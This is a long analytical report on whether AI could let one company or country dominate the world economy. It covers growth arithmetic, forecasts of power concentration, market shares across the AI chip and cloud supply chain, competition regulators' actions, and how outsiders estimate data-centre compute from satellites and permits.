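Production would then accelerate as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. In a middle case, the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and another three take nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling about every six weeks. In a slower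 case, where the doubling time starts at three years and halves after every five doublings, the first five doublings alone take 15 years.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on a very small scale. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But a fruit fly grows on food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to start from ore and sunlight. The analogy shows that fast reproduction is physically possible for something with a brain, but it is little evidence of whether anybody could build an economy that worked that way.

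### The arithmetic of outgrowing

If one economy grows faster than the rest of the world, its share rises towards 100%, however small it was at first. The simplest way to calculate this is with the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's. Each year, that ratio is multiplied by

(1 + leader's growth rate) / (1 + others' growth rate)

The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is about 1 to 3. If a country starting from that share grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The country would produce half of world output (a ratio of 1 to 1) after just under five years and 99% (99 to 1) after about 24 years.

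| Leader's starting share | Leader's yearly growth | Others' yearly growth | Years to half of world output | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (a country) | 10% | 3% | 17 | 87 |
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 5 | 24 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 14 | 71 |
| 25% | 100% | 3% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5% (a company) | 30% | 3% | 23 | 42 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 3% | 8 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3% | 10 | 17 |

Growth of 30% a year means doubling about every two years and eight months, and growth of 100% means doubling every year. Davidson and Hadshar's initial estimate ranges from one year to a few, so its uncertainty covers most of the difference between a company that takes eight years to reach half of world output and one that takes 23.

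No company today produces 0.5% of world output after subtracting payments to suppliers, but starting at 0.1% would add only about two and a half years. The growth would be harder to achieve than the starting share. Half a percent of today's world output is about $640 billion, and after eight doublings the company would produce $164 trillion a year, more than the whole world does now.

The calculations also depend on the leader keeping its growth advantage and putting most of its output into expansion for the entire period. The one-year doubling time assumes that factories mostly build more factories, so if half the output went to customers, shareholders and tax authorities instead, doubling would take about twice as long.

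Prices would also have to hold steady. World output is measured in money, and goods usually become cheaper when a company makes far more of them. If the company doubled its physical production each year but its prices fell by 25% a year relative to everything else, the value of its output would grow by 50% a year, and it would need 14 years instead of eight to reach half of world output.

Finally, how much a large share of the economy concentrates power depends on who controls it. A country that produced 99% of the world's output might contain thousands of competing firms and an elected government. The rest of the world would have little power to resist it, but power inside the country could still be fairly widely spread. A company is run by a board and a chief executive, so its growth would concentrate power more directly.

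### Rivals who catch up

The table assumes that the others never learn to do what the leader does. If they instead followed exactly the same path after a delay, the leader's share would stop rising once they started. A country with 25% of world output whose output doubled every year would reach about 28% if the others started three months later, and 56% if they started two years later.

By this reckoning, a three-month lead in AI is worth very little at the start of an industrial explosion, when production doubles once a year, but would be worth a lot by the end. If production doubled every two weeks, a rival three months behind would have about one-ninetieth of the leader's capacity. To benefit, the leader would have to keep its lead through several years of slower growth, while its rivals could see the new factories going up and knew roughly how to copy them. And if growth stopped because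 energy or materials ran short, the rivals would catch up unless the leader had already claimed those resources or held its rivals back by force.

Countries may also start with different advantages. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might industrialise with AI first even if they fall behind in building the most capable systems. A government that can clear land and direct investment might build factories faster than a democracy with better AI. That would be bad for the democracy, but it also means that leading in AI would not automatically bring control of the economy.

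They also suggest that doubling a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If so, a country could dominate militarily with far less than 99% of the world economy. The claim is plausible when better technology causes the growth. It doesn't hold for economic size in general, since many countries have more than twice the output of a neighbour without being decades ahead in technology.

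### Trade, slow adoption and physical limits

Trade gives other countries a way to share in the leader's growth. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose one of the leader's machines can produce 100 motors or 100 tonnes of copper in a day, and a team abroad can produce one motor or 10 tonnes of copper. The leader gives up one motor for each tonne of copper it produces, while the team gives up only a tenth of a motor. If they trade at half a motor per tonne, the leader gives up half a motor for each tonne instead of a whole one, and the team gets five motors for a day's work instead of one.

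So the rest of the world would have something to sell and would gain from selling it, but the leader could still outgrow the rest of the world. The leader will never give more than one motor for a tonne of copper, because it can make its own at that rate, so the foreign team can never earn more than ten motors a day. Trade has raised the team's income once, while the leader can keep adding machines. People who own something the leader can't reproduce, such as a copper deposit or land for solar panels, are in a stronger position because they can charge more as the leader grows.

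Selling AI creates a more serious problem for the argument. Customers pay for the leader's AI because it makes them more productive, so the more the leader earns this way, the less likely everyone else's growth is to stay at 3%. If others grew by 20% a year with its help, a country growing at 30% would need 14 years to reach half of world output and 71 to reach 99%. The leader could keep its best systems to itself, but it would then need another way to fund its factories. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would push them toward sharing.

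Customers may also take a long time to adopt AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. The personal computer took about 20 years. These are one blogger's guesses, but even three years is much longer than the leads AI companies have had. Slow adoption would delay the leader's income and give competitors time to catch up. It would help the leader only if the leader automated its own operations much faster than others, which is conceivable for a company that designs the technology and has few old habits to change.

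Physical bottlenecks are harder to judge. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a shortage of materials would stop growth, because industries have always found substitutes or better ways to mine, and because the human body shows that a capable "robot" can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. They think energy is the real limit, and that world energy use could rise a thousandfold or more. But past substitutions happened over decades, in an economy growing by a few percent a year. An economy that doubled every year would need new mines, ports and power lines at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold up everything else, but they leave this out of their calculation.

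### Would a government let it happen?

A company that builds factories on this scale needs land, planning permission, electricity and police protection, all of which a government can withhold. With a doubling time of a year, the government would have several years to notice. It could also tax the company, break it up or take it over. Linch, a reader of Cotra's post, replied that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering a state. Nationalisation would stop the company but hand its power to the executive branch.

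The government might not want to intervene. It might rely on the company's taxes and military technology, and fear that slowing the company down would let another country take the lead. In Cotra's scenario, the state has also come to depend on the company's AI for its own defence, so it might no longer be able to act by the time it wanted to. This is most plausible if AI progress is extremely fast. If the company needed years of visible building, the government would have much longer to act before becoming that dependent.

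No comparable authority stands above a country. Other states could impose sanctions, refuse to sell it materials or, in the worst case, attack its factories, but they might not agree on any of these. A country is a more plausible candidate than a company to outgrow the rest of the world, because it starts with a far larger share of world output and fewer people are able to stop it.

### How likely do people think it is?

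No forecast separately estimates the chance that one actor will outgrow the world economy. The closest estimates are in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post by nonplus. It gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that someone builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario would contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

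Routes that involve only the leaders of an AI company add up to about 8%. The figure is low mainly because officials in the company's own country could notice its growing power and stop it. Most of the 23% involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. The 8% includes both companies that become too rich to resist and companies that seize power by other means, so it isn't an estimate of outgrowing alone.

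These probabilities combine one person's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into smaller guesses can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, but it doesn't add evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that such numbers look like the product of a tested method when they may be only guesses. That essay is about human extinction and supports forecasting in general, but its objection applies here too, because there is no record of similar events to check the model against. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages, because it rests on a reason that people can examine.

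In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a much larger group, 272 experts, to assess 24 risks from AI over the following five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this Delphi study, the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

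"Power centralization" received an average severity of 3.47, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. If governments and companies did no more about AI than they do now, the experts estimated an 18% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% chose.

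The 18% and the 23% are estimates of different things. Saeri and colleagues' definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and increased inequality, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to take control. Their threshold for a catastrophe is also much lower. Harm could count if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. But the experts were considering only five years, while nonplus's estimate has no such deadline.

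The study is more informative about how people who work on AI rank this risk against others. They ranked it near the top and expected ordinary precautions to reduce it less than some similarly ranked risks. They estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by governments and companies would lower the chance of power centralisation causing a catastrophe from 18% to 11%, and the chance of competitive races between developers causing one from about 17% to 7%. One participant's explanation was that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, an advantage that technical fixes alone would struggle to reverse. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

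## How concentrated is control of AI infrastructure now?

A few companies already hold parts of the AI supply chain that everyone else needs. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the developers who train models on those chips compete fiercely, and the three largest cloud providers have no larger share of their market than they had in 2023.

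### Shares at each layer

The table below follows the supply chain from lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to finished models. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and the developer figures from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Market analysts at Synergy Research Group compiled the cloud shares. Those for earlier years come from the group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and the rest from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

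Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, comparing how many operations a chip can perform each second with how many Nvidia's H100 can. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

| Layer | Measure and date | Largest suppliers, owners or users | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Commercial makers of extreme-ultraviolet machines, 2026 | ASML only | ASML only |
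| Chip fabrication | Manufacture of advanced AI chips, 2026 | TSMC makes most of them | TSMC already led before the AI boom |
| AI chips | Installed computing power by designer, end of 2025 | Google's chips about 20% of the world total; Nvidia's most of what Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own | Nvidia also led in China until Huawei overtook it |
| Cloud services | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (total 61%) | Total in the same quarter: 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024, 63% in 2025 |
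| Installed AI compute | Ownership, fourth quarter of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% | 63% in the first quarter of 2024 |
| Frontier models | Compute each developer uses, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | OpenAI 1.7, Google DeepMind 1.6, Anthropic 1.2, Meta 1.0, SpaceXAI 0.6 | OpenAI 0.1 in December 2023 |

Buyers have the least choice in the first two layers. A chip manufacturer that lost access to machines from ASML, a Dutch company, could not buy equivalent ones from anyone else. But neither ASML nor TSMC trains frontier models or rents out compute. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can restrict what these companies export, so both the governments and the companies have a good deal of leverage.

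### Ownership has become more concentrated, but cloud revenue has not

Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An article on longform.social gives Epoch's estimates for four other companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over one million for Oracle.

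Competition authorities often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The five largest owners of AI compute contribute about 1,200 points. If no other owner has more than 5% of the compute, the rest add at most 145 points, so the total is below the threshold.

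The index treats the five companies as independent, but all of them are American. If the US government could direct them as one, their combined 71% share would contribute more than 5,000 to the index. The United States is therefore much closer to controlling AI compute at present than any single company is. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, and their share has been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but 100,000 H100s would be only about 0.5% of the world total.

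The cloud figures are evidence against a steady move towards monopoly. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by three. The three leaders' contribution to the index fell from about 1,410 to 1,293. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives them a combined 67% for the second quarter, but the individual shares it lists add up to 63%. The 67% probably covers only public cloud services, for which Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) reports the same combined share in the first quarter.

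Quarterly cloud revenue grew from $68 billion in 2023 to $167.7 billion in 2026, so a stable 61% share of it increased in value from about $41 billion to $102 billion.

Some of the apparent new competitors also depend on the leaders. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that two companies have entered the top ten: SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, with 3% of the market, and Anthropic, with 2%. SpaceX has large data centres of its own, but Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, so customers who buy from Anthropic instead of Amazon may still be using Amazon's chips.

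Planned capital spending suggests that ownership may become even more concentrated. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. By late November, the companies had raised their guidance to more than $760 billion, according to *Off the Rails* (2026) in the investor newsletter Fat Tail Daily.

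That is about 2.3% of US output, although the companies spend some of it abroad and not all of it on AI. The United States spent an average of 2.24% of its output a year on the transcontinental railroads between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*.

### The owners of chips are often not their users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so its ownership figures for both developers are much lower than the number of chips they use.

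The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world's total of around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of compute in operation at 10% to 15%, up from a year earlier. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but its share rose much less because others were buying chips too.

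Much of the remaining compute runs other AI models or services, such as Google's search features and Meta's advertising and content recommendations. Epoch doesn't know how the largest owners divide their chips among these uses, their own AI research and cloud customers. This matters for economic control because a company that could move chips from advertising to research might expand its frontier work without buying more. The estimates for the developers are also uncertain. Google DeepMind could have been using between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so either it or OpenAI may have been the largest user.

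### Why rival models can depend on the same suppliers

The leading model developers are much easier to challenge than the companies that own the chips. As Cotra observed, the leading developers have stayed within months of one another. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, published in July 2026, describes six developers with very similar models, no patents to keep competitors out, and discounts of up to 75%. When one developer finds a profitable use, the others quickly offer something comparable. A rival to TSMC, however, would need years to build factories and learn to run them.

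Competition at one layer therefore does little to create competition at the layer beneath it. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may rely on the same cloud, chip supplier or sales platform. If a bank replaces OpenAI's model with Anthropic's because it is cheaper, its money may now go to Amazon instead of Microsoft. But both clouds rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia relies on TSMC to make them. If TSMC stopped production, being able to switch models would help the bank very little.

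AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI because developers need more and more compute. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic, invests in it and rents compute to it, so Google earns something even when a customer chooses Anthropic's model over Google's.

Suppliers also depend on their customers. Epoch AI reports that four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. These customers can press Nvidia for better terms, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Anthropic can move some work between Amazon and Google. These alternatives weaken Nvidia and the individual cloud providers, but have less effect on TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips regardless of who designs them.

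Long contracts can remove much of a developer's freedom to switch suppliers. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed about $657 billion in infrastructure deals with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others. Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of this even if it never uses the computing capacity. The contracts guarantee it scarce chips, but it could not easily threaten to take that spending elsewhere.

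Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, but not what hardware owners can charge. If more people used AI because models were free, demand for compute could rise and leave data centre owners better off.

### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025. In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in a developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's cloud. Sharma (2026) says in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that the study explains how such deals tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for new cloud providers and independent developers to compete.

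Sharma, who advocates enforcement, calls the study a "playbook" for bringing cases, but it did not require any company to change a contract. By July 2026 the FTC was reportedly also scrutinising Microsoft's AI and cloud practices.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its cloud market investigation in 2025, finding that competition was "not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). Its next step was to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on their conduct.

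The CMA has so far obtained voluntary changes from Amazon and Microsoft instead of opening that investigation for cloud services. ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* reports that the two companies agreed to connect their data centres with rivals', scrap fees for moving data out when a customer changes provider, and reduce fees for customers who use several clouds. The CMA says that barriers remain and that it may still investigate.

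In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including the Copilot AI assistant. The consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* says a final decision is due by February 2027. Designation would not itself change any of Microsoft's practices. A technology industry association complained to ITPro that the CMA had still set no timetable for dealing with software licences that make rival clouds harder to use, even though its cloud investigation had found that those licences harmed competition.

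The European Commission may soon have stronger powers over the same two companies. It opened its inquiries in November 2025, and in June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, as PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026) reports. Gatekeeper status would let the Commission require the companies to sell services separately and make those services work with competitors' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*.

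TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters in early December 2026 to expect a final decision within weeks. According to the Commission, Amazon has 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft has 25%. Amazon replies that the market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already requires clouds to work together. Microsoft points to Google's share.

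Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud business meets the automatic thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. According to *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the European Commission thinks their large customer bases and the cost of switching make them important gateways anyway. If the Commission designates them, they will have six months to comply.

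These cases show that the largest cloud companies still have to answer to authorities, and that they will give up some fees to avoid tougher rules. But the UK and EU remedies mostly help customers switch between clouds. They would not create another TSMC or reduce how much compute the five largest companies own.

### Does scale lower prices?

Large companies may deserve some credit for cheap and rapidly improving AI. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) calls the common warning that a few dominant companies will stifle innovation "mostly wrong". Marciniak is much more worried about concentration, but also accepts that large companies can mobilise resources and make sophisticated tools widely available.

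The economic case rests on fixed costs. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the average cost of serving a customer is

F/n + c

where F is the cost of training, n is the number of customers and c is the cost of running the model for one of them. Take the $480 million estimate for training Grok-4. One developer with 100 million customers would need to recover $4.80 in training costs from each. If four developers each trained a similar model and served 25 million, each would need to recover $19.20 per customer.

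A merger of the four could save $14.40 per customer. Whether customers benefited would depend on how easily they could switch, and the merger would leave them with three fewer alternatives. The saving applies only to the fixed cost F, since each additional customer still uses chips and electricity.

Persuasion argues that developers have long sold access below cost in the hope that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits. If that is right, today's low prices are partly a bet that the market will become concentrated. If several developers survive, or open-weight models stay nearly as good, the bet will fail and customers will keep much of the benefit.

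### Could a bust make the largest companies stronger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He had earlier claimed that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). That figure is probably too high, since Epoch estimates that the three largest owners hold about 55%.

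Railroad companies built far ahead of demand, largely with borrowed money, and many failed in the Panic of 1873. AI companies have also borrowed heavily, taking on $570 billion in new debt in 2026 by July, according to Persuasion. In November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in a single week, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). A fall in share prices makes it harder for unprofitable companies to raise money, though it is not yet a bust in AI itself.

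Smaller companies are more exposed because they pay more to borrow. The Common Dreams column cites economist Dean Baker's report that CoreWeave has to pay 16% interest on long-term debt. A company that borrowed $10 billion for a data centre would owe $1.6 billion a year in interest at 16%, compared with $500 million at 5%. If the data centre earned $600 million a year after running costs, the company could pay the interest at 5% but not at 16%. A cash-rich competitor could then buy the data centre of a company that had borrowed at 16% for perhaps half of what it cost to build.

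The same could happen to a developer with large commitments it can't cancel. Its cloud provider would lose a customer, but might be able to take a bigger stake in the developer in exchange for easier terms. US competition law could make such rescues easier, because a buyer can argue that the company would otherwise fail and leave the market.

A crash would hurt the largest companies too. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in during a recent quarter, according to Common Dreams. Sharma notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, a gain that would reverse if Anthropic's value fell. Sharma wants regulators to unwind such cross-holdings before a crash so that one company's failure doesn't spread to the others.

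A bust can also leave behind cheap infrastructure for newcomers to use, as happened after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that AI probably wouldn't follow this pattern, because the owners of its infrastructure are much better placed to take the gains for themselves. It also says that open-weight models could spread the benefits more widely, since people could keep building on them after their developers failed.

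Wheeler's outcome is plausible if the largest companies keep their access to cash and regulators approve the purchases. Companies outside the top five and outside China own about 24% of the world's AI compute. If the top five bought half of that in a bust, their share would rise from 71% to 83% with no new chips installed.

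## How can outsiders learn who has compute and what it is used for?

Epoch AI estimated who owns the world's AI chips without access to the owners' accounts. Outsiders can do this because compute is physical, unlike an algorithm, which a developer can copy onto a memory stick. A large data centre takes up land and needs a power supply and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs:

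- **Detectability.** Developing or widely deploying a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. One example from 2024 was a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that needed over 25 megawatts (MW). The largest sites now have about 40 times that capacity.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
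- **Quantifiability.** Anyone with access to a data centre can count its chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each type runs.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** So few companies design and make advanced chips that a government wanting to know where the new ones went could start by asking a handful of firms.

The same properties make compute easy to monopolise. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can take it back and competitors can use it at almost no cost, but a competitor who learns where a data centre is still has no chips. A regulator could use excludability to cut off a reckless developer, but an owner can also use it to cut off a rival, and a company that controlled a narrow point in the supply chain could decide who got chips at all. Only detectability mostly favours outsiders, since owners gain little from having buildings that are visible from space.

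### What satellites and permits reveal

Researchers can learn a lot about data centres even if the owners report nothing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that staff find sites through news stories, company announcements and social media, and occasionally by luck, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre nearby. Rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the cooling is particularly hard to hide, because billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat without it.

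Cooling equipment also indicates a data centre's capacity, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate how much heat a unit can remove based on its type, size and number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building stated how much water the towers could handle, which implies almost exactly the same capacity.

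Outsiders learn part of what they know about AI infrastructure from permits, which are public in much of the United States. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so owners need an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Less is known about places where local governments don't put these documents online. Generators are also becoming a less reliable guide to the largest sites, because some owners install far less backup than they would need to keep everything running.

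Estimates of a data centre's power capacity are much better when they draw on several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the capacity of each building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its researchers at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1,500 MW for a single building, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips, but they have no obvious external fans, so Epoch AI can't use its cooling model to estimate their power. Additional analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

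Observers can also study sites in countries that publish very little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of capacity for its computing hardware and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Such estimates can change. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, these figures were lowered in November 2026 from 184 MW and 89,000 H100-equivalents.

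Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness than inaccuracy. Epoch AI's first release covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by December its share had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the remaining compute is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and sites below 100 MW are easy to overlook, rather than because it is secret.

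Anybody can download this data, but some of the best-informed observers work for paying clients. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An investor may therefore know more about a data centre than the people living next to it.

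### From megawatts to operations per second

Outsiders can use power capacity to compare the size of AI data centres. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an "IT power" of 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. IT power is the electrical capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling. This capacity made Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in September 2026. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

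To turn power into a number of chips, Epoch AI divides it by the power that each chip needs, including a share of the equipment around it:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip, with its server × IT overhead)

SpaceX's stock-market filing supplies the power per chip. It lists 110,000 Nvidia chips with 210 MW of "compute power", another 110,000 with 220 MW, and then at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. Altogether that is 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or about 1.89 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Epoch AI takes these megawatts to cover the chips and their servers, and adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings the total to 2.15 kW. Then

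946,000 kW / 2.15 kW ≈ 440,000 chips

Nvidia's published specifications give these chips a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second when they work with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. So

440,000 × 5 × 10^15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second

This equals about 1.1 million H100s.

The first step is partly circular. Epoch AI's 946 MW is the filing's 830 MW plus 14%, so dividing by the power per chip just gives back the filing's chip count. Anyone who suspected SpaceX of exaggerating would want evidence from another source, and Epoch AI has two such checks. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of computing hardware, and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW.

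| Basis of the estimate | IT power | Chips | Peak operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's usual error | 676 MW | 314,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.8 million |
| Cooling equipment | 850 MW | 395,000 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 million |
| Gas turbines | 900 MW | 419,000 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 million |
| Company filing | 946 MW | 440,000 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.1 million |
| High end of Epoch AI's usual error | 1,324 MW | 616,000 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 1.6 million |

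The top and bottom rows apply the factor of 1.4, so about one estimate in five would be off by more than that. The cooling and turbine figures are within about 10% of the filing, which makes a large exaggeration unlikely. Cleanview, a commercial data firm, counts roughly 550,000 chips, which is higher but still inside the range. It also reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power, so someone relying on the electricity company's records would have missed one of the largest data centres in the world.

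All of these rows apply only if the observer knows which type of chip a site uses. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Huawei's Horinger site has about 480, so an observer who assumed Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overstate its compute by a factor of about two and a half. An owner can also replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's compute will grow four and a half times by 2028 while its power grows by only two thirds.

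### Why capacity doesn't reveal the user or the purpose

If Colossus 2's chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, to allow for time spent waiting for data, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 hours. A US executive order required developers to report training runs of that size until the government rescinded it in January 2025. The estimate shows that whoever uses Colossus 2 could train a very large model, but not that anyone is doing so, because the chips could instead be used to answer questions or write software for customers.

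Satellite images also don't show who uses a data center. Colossus 1 had the same fans and turbines before and after May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* names Anthropic as the user because of that agreement. Epoch AI has no such evidence for Google's Omaha site and marks its suggestion that Google DeepMind is the user as speculative. For Colossus 2, a newer site in the same city as Colossus 1, Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users but doesn't say how much of it each one has.

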